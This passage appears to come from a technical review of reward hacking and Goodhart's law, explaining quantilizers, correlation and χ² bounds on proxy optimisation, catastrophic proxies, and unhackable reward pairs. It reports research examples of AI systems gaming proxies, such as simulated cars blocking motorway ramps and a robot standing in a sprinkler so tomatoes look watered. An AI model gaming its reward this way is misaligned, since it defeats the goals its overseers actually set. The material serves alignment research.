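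*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) finds the same effect for questions with right and wrong answers. Right answers score higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers are more spread out. If both sets of scores are normal, the highest-scoring wrong answer catches up with the highest-scoring right one after roughly this many attempts:

n* = e^((difference in averages)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²))

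With averages one point apart and standard deviations of 1 and 1.3, the formula gives about 260 attempts. If the second standard deviation is 1.2 instead, it gives about 270,000. These are only rough estimates, but they show that a small difference in the tails can greatly change the safe amount of selection.

Heavy-tailed error can do even more harm when it also depends on true value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same small variance at every level of true value. Only the thickness of the error's tail varies with true value, and the tail is thickest for the worst outcomes. As selection on the proxy increases without limit, expected true value falls to minus infinity.

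Majka and El-Mhamdi give another example, in which true value can't go below zero and large errors occur mostly when it is near zero. As the threshold m rises, expected true value falls towards zero in proportion to 1/m^(b−1), where b describes how quickly the error's tail falls. Oddly, a lighter tail (a larger b) makes expected true value fall faster. Doubling a high threshold divides it by about four if b is 3, and by about eight if b is 4. With a lighter tail, an error that large is stronger evidence that true value is close to zero.

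In both constructions, we can shrink the errors until the correlation is as close to 1 as we like (for Majka and El-Mhamdi's example, if b is above 3), and the limit stays the same. So no correlation below 1 can rule out the worst outcome by itself. But these results are about unlimited selection, and they don't show that anyone would select hard enough to see the harm.

### Is severe failure the default?

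*Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that "strong" Goodhart, in which more optimisation lowers true value, is a plausible default for general-purpose AI. According to the paper, avoiding this outcome requires the error to have a lighter tail than true value. But human preferences are complex, and a proxy leaves many aspects of them unconstrained, so the error can grow in many directions. Because nobody can tell in advance when more optimisation will start to lower true value, the paper calls for a principled limit on how strongly developers optimise such systems.

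The paper also states that the theorems cover only specific families of distributions and that people can't know the tail of the real error. These limitations weaken the claim about a default. Not knowing the tail is a reason for caution, but it doesn't make a heavy tail likely. The argument also gives little indication of how severe the failure would be. With independent errors, true value can fall a long way from its peak without dropping below where it started. For active harm to occur, the large errors would have to fall mainly on bad outcomes, which is a separate claim about the world.

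A review published alongside *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* questions whether independent noise is the right starting point. In its example, an expert rates AI-written proposals for making AI safe, and the ratings may be good for ordinary proposals but worthless for one that contains superhumanly clever manipulation. This kind of error depends on the type of proposal, so knowing how the ratings of ordinary proposals vary would not reveal it.

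Because nobody knows whether true value is heavy-tailed, Thomas and Kwa recommend trying to make the error light-tailed, which would be safe in either case if the error were independent. Majka and El-Mhamdi call for studies of which real tasks have heavy tails. Gui and colleagues have begun to look at tests where a computer can check the answers. They found few cases in which picking from more answers made the results worse, and all of these were in code generation.

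However, such tests can't show what much stronger selection would do. Suppose that two proxies behave identically except among the top one in a million scores. Gui and colleagues prove that if each proxy is used to pick the highest-scoring of 1,000 options, their average results differ by at most 0.1% of the full range of true value. With a million options, the gap could be as large as 63%.

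## How much optimisation can a given correlation support?

Tests on ordinary outputs can support a guarantee about how a proxy behaves under moderate selection, but they can't show how it behaves under extreme selection. The guarantee depends on how close the proxy is to true value over the reference distribution and how far the AI moves from that distribution.

### A limit on the average error

Suppose the error has an average absolute size of ε over the reference distribution. An AI ranks the options by proxy score and picks at random from the top fraction q. At worst, all of the error is in those options, so its average size among them is at most ε/q. Picking the highest-scoring of n random options has a limit of nε, because it can't make any option more than n times as likely as it was in the reference distribution.

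True value is the proxy minus the error, so the average true value of the selected options is at least their average proxy score minus ε/q. In the railway example with one crash per 1,000 cases, the proxy is wrong by 1.0 on the crash and exactly right otherwise, so ε is 0.001.

| Options kept, by proxy score | Limit on average error | Chance of a crash | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.001 | 0.1% | 0.67 |
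| Top 1 in 10 | 0.01 | 1% | 0.89 |
| Top 1 in 100 | 0.1 | 10% | 0.81 |
| Top 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 100% | 0 |

The actual error equals the limit in every row, so nobody could prove a tighter limit from ε and q alone. Keeping the top tenth gives almost the best possible result of 0.9, but the top 1 in 1,000 contains only crashes.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) used the same reasoning to design an AI she called a quantilizer, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises her work. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution of actions, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. It then picks at random from the top fraction q of that distribution, as ranked by the proxy.

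Taylor's guarantee limits the expected harm that the proxy leaves out. For a quantilizer that uses the top 10% of actions, this harm is at most 10 times that of the base distribution, and for one that uses the top 1%, at most 100 times. Suppose an AI trades shares and its proxy counts only profit. If human traders would accidentally crash the market once in a million days, a quantilizer that picks each day's plan from the top 1% of their plans would do so at most once in 10,000 days.

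Taylor also showed that no other strategy with the same guarantee gets a higher expected proxy score. To keep the guarantee whatever the hidden costs are, a strategy can't make any action more than 1/q times as likely as before, since that action might be the only harmful one. A quantilizer gets the highest expected proxy score within this limit by raising the best-scoring actions to 1/q times their old probability until the total reaches 1.

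The guarantee is useful only if the base distribution rarely causes the hidden harm. *When to use quantilization* defends this assumption by arguing that designers may forget to include some failures in the proxy, but shouldn't overlook mistakes they often make themselves. The argument is more convincing for familiar tasks than for new ones, where people have had little chance to learn which of their actions are harmful.

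Repeated decisions are another difficulty. If an AI makes ten choices, each from the top 10% of actions, some sequences become 10 billion times as likely as under the base distribution. A series of trades might crash the market even though each trade looks ordinary. MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions and gives a polynomial-time algorithm.

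Quantilizers also give up performance. If people would find a particular cure for a disease once in a billion attempts, a quantilizer that uses their top 1 in 1,000 attempts would find it at most once in a million. A quantilizer can make good human behaviour much more common, but it can't reliably produce anything the base distribution almost never contains.

### From average error to correlation

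Using the ε/q limit requires knowing the size of the error in the same units as true value. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from correlation instead. They compare an AI's policy (its rule for choosing actions) with a base policy, such as typical human driving or a chatbot before tuning. They call a proxy "r-correlated" if it has a positive correlation r with true value over the situations and actions that the base policy produces.

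In their definition, reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy achieves less true value than the base policy. This corresponds to active harm, so a policy that only loses the gains from optimisation doesn't count. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a stricter standard, where hacking begins when further optimisation raises the proxy but lowers true value.

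Laidlaw and colleagues measure how far a policy P has moved from the base policy Q by the chi-squared (χ²) divergence:

χ²(P‖Q) = sum over outcomes of P(x) × (P(x)/Q(x) − 1)

The ratio P(x)/Q(x) is how many times as likely the new policy makes outcome x. The divergence is the average of this ratio over the new policy's behaviour, minus 1. Keeping the top fraction q makes each remaining outcome 1/q times as likely, so the divergence is 1/q − 1, which is 99 for the top 1 in 100 and 999 for the top 1 in 1,000.

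The KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of the ratio, so it is 4.6 and 6.9 nats in these two cases. The rare exploit illustrating Kwa and colleagues' theorem has a KL divergence of only about 0.0003 nats but a χ² divergence of about 500 million.

Their theorem puts a lower limit on the change in true value:

gain in true value ≥ (1/r) × (gain in proxy − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

Both gains are changes in the average relative to the base policy, measured in standard deviations under that policy. The new policy must do only things that the base policy has some chance of doing. Otherwise, the correlation gives no information about the result, and the χ² divergence is infinite.

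The proof is short. Let u and v be the proxy and true value in standard units under the base policy, and consider the difference u − rv. Under the base policy, it has an average of zero and a variance of 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving to a new policy can change the average of any quantity by at most its standard deviation times √χ². Under the new policy, therefore:

average u − r × average v ≤ √((1 − r²) × χ²)

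Solving for the average of v gives the theorem.

Laidlaw and colleagues show that the guaranteed gain cannot exceed √χ² times (1 − √(1 − r²))/r. This multiplier is about 0.63 at a correlation of 0.9 and 0.27 at 0.5, so the factor 1/r does not mean that a worse proxy has a larger guaranteed gain.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, sharpen the result. They work out the lowest true value that a policy could have, given the correlation:

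gain in true value ≥ r × gain in proxy − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − (gain in proxy)²)

The railway example reaches this worst case exactly. Its proxy has a correlation of about 0.988 with true value when crashes occur once in 1,000 cases. A policy that always crashes the trains raises the average proxy score by 1.62 standard deviations and has a χ² divergence of 999. The formula allows a loss of up to 3.23 standard deviations, which equals the fall in true value from 0.67 to 0. So a proxy that is right about everything except one rare disaster is enough to produce the worst case.

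### The correlation needed for a guaranteed gain

Suppose that the proxy is normally distributed and an AI picks at random from the top fraction q. Let m be the average proxy score of that fraction in standard units. Either formula then guarantees some gain in true value only if:

r > √(1 − m²/(1/q − 1))

The table gives the results of this worst-case calculation. The last column shows what the same proxy would deliver if true value and error were jointly normal.

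| Options kept | Average proxy score (m) | Correlation needed to guarantee any gain | Gain at that correlation in the normal case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 in 10 | 1.75 | 0.811 | 1.42 |
| Top 1 in 100 | 2.67 | 0.9635 | 2.57 |
| Top 1 in 1,000 | 3.37 | 0.9943 | 3.35 |
| Top 1 in a million | 4.95 | 0.99999 | 4.95 |

The required correlation rises quickly, and few real proxies could meet the last two requirements. But correlations this high are required only to rule out every possible way of losing. Much lower ones can be enough, as in the normal case.

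The two columns differ so much because correlation gives little information about where the errors are. If we keep the top 1 in 1,000 options using a proxy with a correlation of 0.99, then in the worst case, true value follows the proxy almost perfectly for 99.9% of options and drops by about 4.5 standard deviations for the highest-scoring 0.1%. The selected options are on average 1.1 standard deviations worse than a random option. In the normal case, with the same correlation, they would be 3.3 standard deviations better.

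The sharper formula can also show how hard to select. Selecting too weakly wastes a good proxy, and selecting too hard uses up the guarantee. For a normal proxy, the largest guaranteed gains are:

| Correlation | Best fraction to keep | Guaranteed gain | Gain in the normal case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Top 21% | 0.64 | 1.24 |
| 0.99 | Top 4% | 1.51 | 2.13 |
| 0.999 | Top 0.5% | 2.27 | 2.89 |

Raising the correlation from 0.9 to 0.999 allows about 40 times as much selection and more than triples the guaranteed gain.

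At correlations below about 0.60, keeping only the top-scoring fraction of options doesn't guarantee any gain, whatever the fraction. Gentler methods still can, because they don't multiply the probability of the best-scoring options by as much. With the e^(kU) weighting and a small enough k, any positive correlation guarantees some gain, but it may be tiny. At a correlation of 0.5, this weighting can guarantee a gain of at most about 0.1 standard deviations.

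### Tests in simulated tasks

Laidlaw and colleagues tested their approach in five settings where optimising a proxy was known to go wrong. In one, an AI controlled a few of the cars in a traffic simulation. The true objective was to minimise total commuting time, and the proxy was average speed. Under normal human driving, higher average speed correlated with less commuting time. When the team optimised speed alone, the AI's cars blocked the motorway on-ramps. Traffic on the motorway moved faster, while drivers on the ramps waited indefinitely.

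The other settings were:

- a pandemic simulation, where the proxy ignored the political cost of lockdowns
- a diabetes simulation, where the proxy gave priority to saving money on insulin
- a chatbot trained on a small reward model, with a larger one standing in for true value
- a small grid world, where a robot could water tomatoes or stand in a sprinkler that made them all look watered.

The team optimised each proxy first without limits and then with penalties for moving away from the base policy. The usual penalty for chatbots compares the actions that the optimised and base policies choose in each situation. Under the theorem, the penalty should instead compare their occupancy measures, meaning how often each policy reaches each situation and takes each action there. In the diabetes simulation, giving slightly less insulin each time barely changes the actions, but over many steps it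 moves the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range.

The table shows the median true value over five training runs, using the best penalty strength for each method. Higher is better.

| Setting | Base policy | No limit | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on occupancy | Trained on true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
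| Diabetes (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |
| Grid world | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Unlimited optimisation did harm in all five settings, although every proxy was positively correlated with true value under the base policy. With the χ² penalty, the same proxies improved on the base policy every time. The choice between χ² and KL mattered less than the choice between comparing actions and comparing occupancy (how often each situation arises). In the pandemic simulation, a KL penalty on occupancy did best, at −10.24. For a chatbot that gives one answer at a time, the two comparisons are equivalent.

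Limiting optimisation can also prevent much of the possible improvement. In the traffic and diabetes simulations, training with the χ² penalty achieved about 85% of the improvement that came from training on true value. In the pandemic simulation it achieved only 11%, so the AI avoided harm but remained far from a good policy.

These figures have two limitations. Liu and colleagues point out that choosing the best penalty strength required the true value, which developers wouldn't have. The chatbot's "true value" was also just a better reward model, and the team found that an AI could exploit it too with enough optimisation.

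The penalties also relied on a neural network to estimate the divergence. Liu and colleagues found that the original training procedure left this network poorly trained, so some policies still reached situations that the base policy never visits, which the theorem does not cover. Training the network more thoroughly greatly reduced the problem.

### Planning for the worst true value

Liu and colleagues turned their sharper formula into a training method. The AI maximises the lowest true value consistent with an assumed correlation, rather than the proxy itself. They tested the method in the same five kinds of setting and report better worst-case results than the earlier method, and similar results on the actual true value.

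They also tried a version that assumes true value is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and acceleration. This assumption rules out many implausible worst cases, so the AI can be less cautious. But this version's advantage shrank when true value depended on features missing from the proxy. The assumption therefore suits a tradeoff proxy better than a subset proxy.

Both versions need a value for the correlation, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a principled way to choose it. They tried several values and kept the one that gave the best worst-case result. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for diabetes. These are settings for the training method, not measurements of how good the proxies were. If the real correlation is lower than the assumed one, the guarantee no longer holds.

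### Low error in training and poor results in use

Developers usually judge a reward model by its average error on a sample of answers. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) shows why a low average error doesn't ensure good results. The paper measures regret, which is how much lower the true value of an AI's answers is than that of a better policy's answers. Regret depends partly on coverage, C, which equals 1 plus the χ² divergence between the better policy and the original model. A high C means that the original model rarely produces the better policy's answers.

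If the reward model's root-mean-square error is s, they prove that any method of choosing answers can face a case in which:

regret ≥ ¼ × s × √C

Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, s is 0.02 and C is 400. The reward model looks very accurate, but the regret can still be at least 0.1, five times the typical error. A better selection method can't remove this regret, because the reward model doesn't contain the information needed to find the better answers.

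Best-of-N selection, which picks the highest-scoring of N answers, works well when N is suitable, but Huang and colleagues prove that it eventually gets worse as N grows. They propose a replacement that limits the χ² divergence from the original model, and show that its results don't get worse however many answers it draws. In tests on school mathematics problems, accuracy under best-of-N rose and then fell, while accuracy under the new method levelled off.

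The result depends on how one measures a reward model's error. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) objects to squared error because multiplying all of a reward model's scores by 10 changes the squared error but not which answer ranks first. Using other measures of error and performance, the paper finds that best-of-N selection is optimal after all. But it agrees that reward hacking can occur when N is large, and it proposes its own penalty on answers that the original model was unlikely to give.

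### What it costs to hold back

Cross and colleagues see their results on catastrophic proxies as a reason to favour designs that limit optimisation, such as quantilizers. The main objection is that such limits give up value. MIRI accepts in its summary that avoiding extreme strategies reduces the benefits of very capable AI systems along with the risks.

How much is lost by limiting selection depends on how the errors are distributed. When they are normally distributed, someone who keeps the top 1 in 100 options instead of the top 1 in a million gives up nearly half of the available gain and is no safer. In the earlier heavy-tailed example, selecting harder than about 1 in 25,000 only made things worse. A developer who limits selection without knowing which case applies may be giving up gain unnecessarily.

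Staying close to the base policy sacrifices less when that policy is better. Laidlaw and colleagues note that if the base policy is already close to the best possible, an AI that improves on it must also be close to the best possible. Developers could also work in stages, each time selecting mildly, collecting new human judgements of the results, and using the improved system as the next base policy. But the correlation tends to fall at each stage. In the normal case, a proxy that starts at 0.9 has a correlation of only 0.65 among the top tenth of options, so the second stage can safely use much less selection than the first, unless the new judgements also improve the proxy.

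Competition is harder to deal with, because the proxy score is often the only visible result. On the railway, an operator that keeps the top tenth of options averages a proxy score of 0.90, while a rival that optimises without limit scores 1.00. The first operator's trains crash once in 100 cases and the rival's crash every time, but a customer who compared the scores would choose the rival. A careful developer can use the theorems to work out how far it can safely go, but they give its competitors no reason to stop there. Where a rival's AI can harm everyone, one developer's restraint protects people only from that developer's own system.

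## How close must values be to survive unlimited optimisation?

An AI that optimises its proxy without limit does little harm if the proxy is close to true value on every outcome. But a large error on even one outcome can, depending on which outcome it is, lead to the worst result, even if the proxy is accurate everywhere else.

### Why a small error everywhere is enough

Suppose that the error is at most ε, in either direction, for every possible outcome. Let x be the outcome with the highest proxy score and y the outcome with the highest true value. Then:

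V(x) ≥ U(x) − ε ≥ U(y) − ε ≥ V(y) − 2ε

The first and last steps use the limit on the error. The middle step holds because no outcome has a higher proxy score than x. An AI that picks x therefore loses at most 2ε of true value compared with the best possible choice.

On the railway, the best setting has a true value of 0.9 and the next best 0.7. If every proxy score is within 0.05 of the true value, the AI must pick a setting worth at least 0.8, so it sends both trains straight. If the errors can reach 0.1, the proxy might score both settings at 0.8, and the AI could pick the worse one and lose 0.2, the most the formula allows.

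The same reasoning covers weaker optimisation and choices between gambles. If a change in an AI's behaviour raises the average proxy score, it can lower the average true value by at most 2ε, so no level of optimisation pressure can cause serious active harm.

Uniform closeness is a stricter condition than necessary, because overestimates and underestimates have different effects. The proof still works if the proxy overrates no outcome by more than ε and underrates at least one of the best outcomes by no more than ε. It can underrate every other outcome by any amount. For example, a railway proxy that gives 0.9 to the straight setting and 0 to the other three is badly wrong about two of them, but it still gives the best setting the highest score. A designer could therefore give low scores to anything unfamiliar, though this would miss some good outcomes. It is harder to make sure that no bad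 outcome gets a high score.

### Why sampling can't establish it

A random sample can estimate how common large errors are, but it can't rule them out. If someone checks n outcomes and finds no large error, they can be 95% confident that large errors make up less than about 3/n of the distribution. Even after a million such checks, up to three outcomes in a million could be badly wrong, and one is enough for an unlimited optimiser to go wrong. On the version of the railway where one case in 1,000 is a crash, 1,000 random checks would miss every crash 37% of the time.

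Knowing that similar outcomes have similar scores helps to limit the proxy's possible error, meaning the gap between the proxy and true value. Suppose that n numbers between 0 and 1 describe each outcome, and that changing each number by at most 0.05 changes neither the proxy nor true value by more than 0.05. Someone could then divide the space of outcomes into cells with sides of 0.1 and check the error at the centre of each. No error elsewhere could exceed the largest one they found by more than 0.1. But this takes 10ⁿ checks, which is 1,000 for three numbers, 10 billion for ten and 10¹⁰⁰ for a hundred.

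Developers could instead check only the outcome the AI is about to cause. One check would be enough if they could foresee that outcome and judge it correctly. Foreseeing and judging the outcome get harder as the AI's plans become more complicated. If their judgement is wrong in the same way as the proxy, the check won't reveal the error.

### Agreement on almost every outcome

Cross and colleagues ask whether a test for the share of outcomes on which a proxy is wrong could keep out catastrophic proxies. Their answer covers many kinds of optimisation. They define an optimiser as any rule that takes a proxy, a starting distribution that gives every outcome some chance, and an amount of power k, and returns a new distribution. The rule must meet four conditions:

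- With k at zero, the distribution stays the same.
- More power never lowers the average proxy score.
- As k grows without limit, the chance of getting a score above any level short of the maximum approaches 1.
- The average score approaches its maximum.

The e^(kU) weighting meets these conditions, and so does a rule that directly picks one of the highest-scoring outcomes. The last two conditions are equivalent when scores have upper and lower limits. Without both limits, one condition can hold without the other. For example, an optimiser could put nearly all the probability on worthless outcomes and a tiny amount on ever more valuable ones, so that the average rose without limit while the typical result stayed worthless.

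Their definition of a catastrophic proxy is demanding because the proxy must lead to the worst outcome under every such optimiser. If a good outcome and a terrible one tie for the highest proxy score, the proxy isn't catastrophic, because some optimiser would pick the good one.

Their first model has a finite number of outcomes, N, with scores from 0 to 1. The test ensures that the proxy differs from true value on at most a share β of the outcomes. If true value isn't the same everywhere and no outcome has a perfect score of 1, they prove that a catastrophic proxy can pass the test exactly when:

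β ≥ 1/N

The proof raises the proxy score of the worst outcome to 1 and leaves every other score unchanged, as in the original railway example. A catastrophic proxy can therefore pass any test that allows even one error.

Perfect outcomes make the test more useful. If M outcomes have a true value of 1, and true value takes at least three different levels, a catastrophic proxy can pass exactly when:

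β ≥ (M + 1)/N

The table below changes the railway example so that sending both trains straight is perfect.

| Switch setting | True value | Proxy with one error | Proxy with two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The proxy with one error isn't catastrophic, because the crash only ties with the best setting. A second error, which lowers the best setting's score, is needed to make the crash the only top scorer.

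But a proxy that isn't catastrophic can still do harm. If all four settings start out equally likely, weighting them by e^(kU), with the one-error proxy as U, ends in a crash half the time. This lowers the average true value slightly, from 0.525 to 0.5. The second theorem also relies on a fixed scale. If the proxy could give the crash a score of 1.1, one error would again be enough for catastrophe.

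Such tests soon become impractical as the world grows. Each additional switch doubles the number of settings, so a junction with 20 switches has about a million settings. If none of the settings is perfect, a test has to rule out an error rate of one in a million.

### A thin spike in a continuous world

In their second model, Cross and colleagues describe each outcome by a list of numbers between 0 and 1, which could represent the positions of a fixed number of atoms in a box. True value and the proxy are both continuous, meaning they have no sudden jumps, and both cover the full range from 0 to 1. A proxy passes the test if the chance of an error larger than α is less than β when outcomes are sampled from some spread-out distribution.

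They prove that a catastrophic proxy can always pass, whatever the true value is and however small α and β are. A case with a single number shows how. Suppose that every outcome between 0 and 1 is equally likely, that an outcome's true value is the number itself, and that the test allows errors above 0.1 on fewer than 1 in 1,000 outcomes. The construction starts with true value and changes it in three steps:

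1. Raise every score below 0.05 to 0.05 and lower every score above 0.95 to 0.95. No error so far exceeds 0.05.
2. Add a narrow spike at the worst outcome, 0, which rises to a score of 1 and is only 0.0003 wide.
3. Add a downward spike of the same radius somewhere else, such as 0.5, so that the proxy also reaches 0.

The two spikes cover only 0.09% of outcomes, so the proxy passes the test. Its correlation with true value is about 0.999. But the worst outcome has the highest proxy score, and every optimiser ends up at that outcome as its power grows.

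Moderate optimisation would probably miss the spike. Only about 1 outcome in 63,000 scores above 0.95, so an AI that takes the best of 1,000 random outcomes has about a 1.6% chance of landing in the spike. An AI that takes the best of a million almost certainly lands there. A stricter test forces the spike to be thinner, which allows more optimisation before the failure but never prevents it.

The proof requires a sampling distribution that gives no single outcome a positive probability. If there were a single worst outcome and people always sampled it, the proxy couldn't give it a high score. But Cross and colleagues point out that this hardly helps, because the proxy can still give a high score to an outcome right next to it, whose true value is almost as low.

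### Do such proxies arise in practice?

Cross and colleagues stress that they prove only that catastrophic proxies exist, not that training is likely to produce one. They describe the proxy in their continuous proof as unnatural, and they expect most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned.

The harm also depends on where the spike is. The construction reaches the worst outcome by putting the largest error exactly at that outcome. If a single narrow spike fell at a random place in the one-number example, unlimited optimisation would give an average true value of 0.5, the same as picking at random. On average, the benefit of optimising would be lost, but there would be no active harm. The theorem therefore shows that a high rate of agreement can't rule out the worst outcome, but it doesn't show that the worst outcome is typical.

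To estimate how likely catastrophe is, we would need a probability distribution over the proxies that training could produce. One candidate is a simplicity prior, which gives simpler functions a higher probability. Some evidence suggests that machine learning favours simple functions. A common measure of a function's simplicity is the length of the shortest program that computes it, and each extra bit roughly halves the function's probability.

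Cross and colleagues explain that this doesn't settle the question, because the length of a program depends on the programming language (formally, the choice of universal Turing machine). Someone could design a language with a one-bit command for a particular catastrophic proxy, which would give that proxy a probability of at least one half. In another language, the same proxy might need a thousand extra bits and be practically impossible. A useful estimate would require knowing which functions a real training process treats as simple.

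### When can one reward safely stand in for another?

A stricter standard would require that improving the proxy never lowers true value. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) study when this is possible. They call two reward functions hackable if, for some pair of policies, one function gives a higher average reward to the first policy and the other gives a higher average reward to the second. Otherwise, the functions are unhackable.

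Their example is a robot that can clean any combination of three rooms. The numbers below are the rewards for the attic, bedroom and kitchen, in that order.

| True value | Proxy | Hackable? |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes: the proxy ranks the attic alone above the other two rooms |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes: the proxy ranks the attic and bedroom above the kitchen alone |

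A designer can sometimes safely leave one room out of the proxy, but not two, and can safely ignore differences between rooms only if they are small. Skalse and colleagues' informal rule is that a designer can overlook some details if together they matter less than any single detail the proxy includes.

But the safe pairs are no longer safe if the robot can act at random. In the first row, a robot that always cleans only the attic scores 1 on the proxy and has a true value of 1. A robot that always cleans the kitchen, and cleans the attic nine times out of ten, scores 0.9 on the proxy but has a true value of 1.9.

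Skalse and colleagues prove that when an AI can use any policy, including random ones, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same score. This is because a policy's average reward is a weighted sum of how often it reaches each situation and takes each action there. Outside those two cases, the weights differ enough that some small change in behaviour will raise one sum and lower the other.

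Considering only near-optimal policies doesn't help, because an AI can still change its policy slightly in every direction. Considering only nearly deterministic policies doesn't help either. With a finite set of policies, however, every reward function can be safely paired with at least one other that is non-trivial and doesn't rank the policies identically.

Being unhackable is a much higher standard than surviving unlimited optimisation. Suppose a railway proxy scores the four settings 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0, when their true values are 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0. The proxy ranks the settings correctly, so an unlimited optimiser picks the best one. The pair is still hackable, because switching from the second setting to a coin toss between the first and third raises the proxy score from 0.5 to 0.65 but lowers the true value from 0.7 to 0.65.

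Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict and that a hackable proxy won't necessarily lead to hacking. They suggest a more lenient version that counts a disagreement only if it lowers true value by more than a set amount. Uniform closeness guarantees such a limit, because if every error is at most ε, a change that improves the proxy can lower true value by at most 2ε.

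They still conclude that a reward for doing one narrow task well is almost never equivalent to human values as a whole, so some way of doing the task better will make things worse overall. They therefore recommend using learned rewards to train a policy in a safe, controlled setting, then checking the policy itself before deployment.

### Distances that limit the loss

*STARC* (2023) replaces the yes-or-no question with a family of distances between reward functions. Two reward functions are at distance zero exactly when they rank all policies the same way. Worst-case regret is the most true value that someone could lose by switching to a policy that scores at least as high on the proxy. It is guaranteed to be small when the distance is small and large when the distance is large.

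*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) argues that one of these is the right way to measure the difference, because any other distance with both properties agrees with it up to constant factors. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) showed that as an earlier distance, EPIC, tends to zero, so does the regret from optimising the wrong reward.

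These results rely on assumptions that exclude the thin spike, so they don't conflict with it. They apply to environments with a finite number of situations and actions or, in one version of the EPIC result, to rewards that change gradually. In a fixed finite environment, a large error on even one outcome adds to the total distance.

But that contribution can be extremely small. If N outcomes are equally common, an average error of ε allows an error of Nε on one of them. For the junction with 20 switches, guaranteeing that the worst error stays below 0.1 would require an average error of less than about one in ten million. A small enough distance does guarantee safety, but in a large world that distance may be far too small for anyone to measure.

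### How much must designers communicate?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom and others have argued that even slight errors in an AI's rewards could be catastrophic, because AI systems may tend to seek power. Skalse and colleagues noted in 2022 that nobody had rigorously established this. Marklund and colleagues offer a formal argument for a related claim. They calculate how much information about human values a proxy must contain for unlimited optimisation of it to be safe.

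In the model, a designer fixes the proxy without knowing the environment the AI will act in. The AI then learns about the environment and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy score. The proxy is consequentialist, meaning it scores only outcomes, not the actions that lead to them. An AI that learns to imitate human actions isn't optimising this kind of objective.

Their lower limit on the information depends on three numbers:

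- The safety threshold (t) is the lowest average true value that doesn't count as catastrophic.
- The baseline (b) is the best average result of expertly optimising a score unrelated to human values, plus half the standard deviation of the results.
- The attainability (a) of an outcome is the chance that a capable AI could bring about exactly that outcome if it tried, averaged over the environments it might face. The formula uses the highest attainability of any outcome.

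True values range from −1 to 1, and the threshold is no lower than the baseline. Marklund and colleagues prove that a safe proxy must contain at least this many bits of information about true value:

bits ≥ (1/a) × [t log₂(t/b) + (1 − t) log₂((1 − t)/(1 − b))]

The part in square brackets is the KL divergence between two coins, one that lands heads with probability t and one that does so with probability b. With a threshold of 0.5 and a baseline of 0.01, it comes to about 2.33 bits:

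0.5 × log₂(50) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.99) ≈ 2.82 − 0.49 = 2.33

If no outcome has an attainability above one in a million, the proxy needs at least 2.33 million bits.

Marklund and colleagues explain the multiplication with a toy model in which 1% of outcomes are safe and the rest are unsafe. The outcomes fall at random into a million groups, and the environment makes only one group attainable. The designer doesn't know which, so the proxy has to work for all of them. If the proxy contains no information about human values, its highest-scoring outcome in each group has a 1% chance of being safe. Raising that chance to 50% takes at least 2.33 bits of information per group. Outcomes in one group give no information about those in another, so the designer needs at least 2.33 million bits in total.

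The table shows how the requirement changes with the assumptions.

| Threshold | Baseline | Attainability | Minimum information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 1 in a million | 0.21 million bits |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 1 in a million | 2.33 million bits |
| 0.5 | 1 in a billion | 1 in a million | 13.9 million bits |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 1 in a billion | 2.33 billion bits |

Attainability has by far the largest effect. Making the baseline ten million times smaller raises the requirement only sixfold, while making attainability 1,000 times smaller raises it 1,000-fold.

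These amounts of information are not obviously unattainable. If designers relied only on human choices between two outcomes, each choice would supply at most one bit, so 2.33 million bits would take at least 2.33 million choices. Collecting that many would be expensive but possible. Stored as a computer file, 2.33 million bits would take up about 290 kilobytes, less than a typical phone photo.

Marklund and colleagues expect the real requirement to be much larger. In their example, a coding agent maintains a company's software, and an outcome is the complete record of future requests, data and logs. Describing one record might take terabytes, and the designer might need to cover millions or billions of them.

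However, the formula depends on how hard an acceptable record is to identify, not on the record's length. For the bracket to reach one terabyte at a threshold of 0.5, the baseline would have to be about 1/2^(16 trillion). Acceptable records could be that rare, because almost every possible terabyte is random noise. But then the short rule "no random noise" would exclude nearly all the unacceptable records, which contradicts the theorem's assumption that no such rule exists.

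### Are the values of different outcomes independent?

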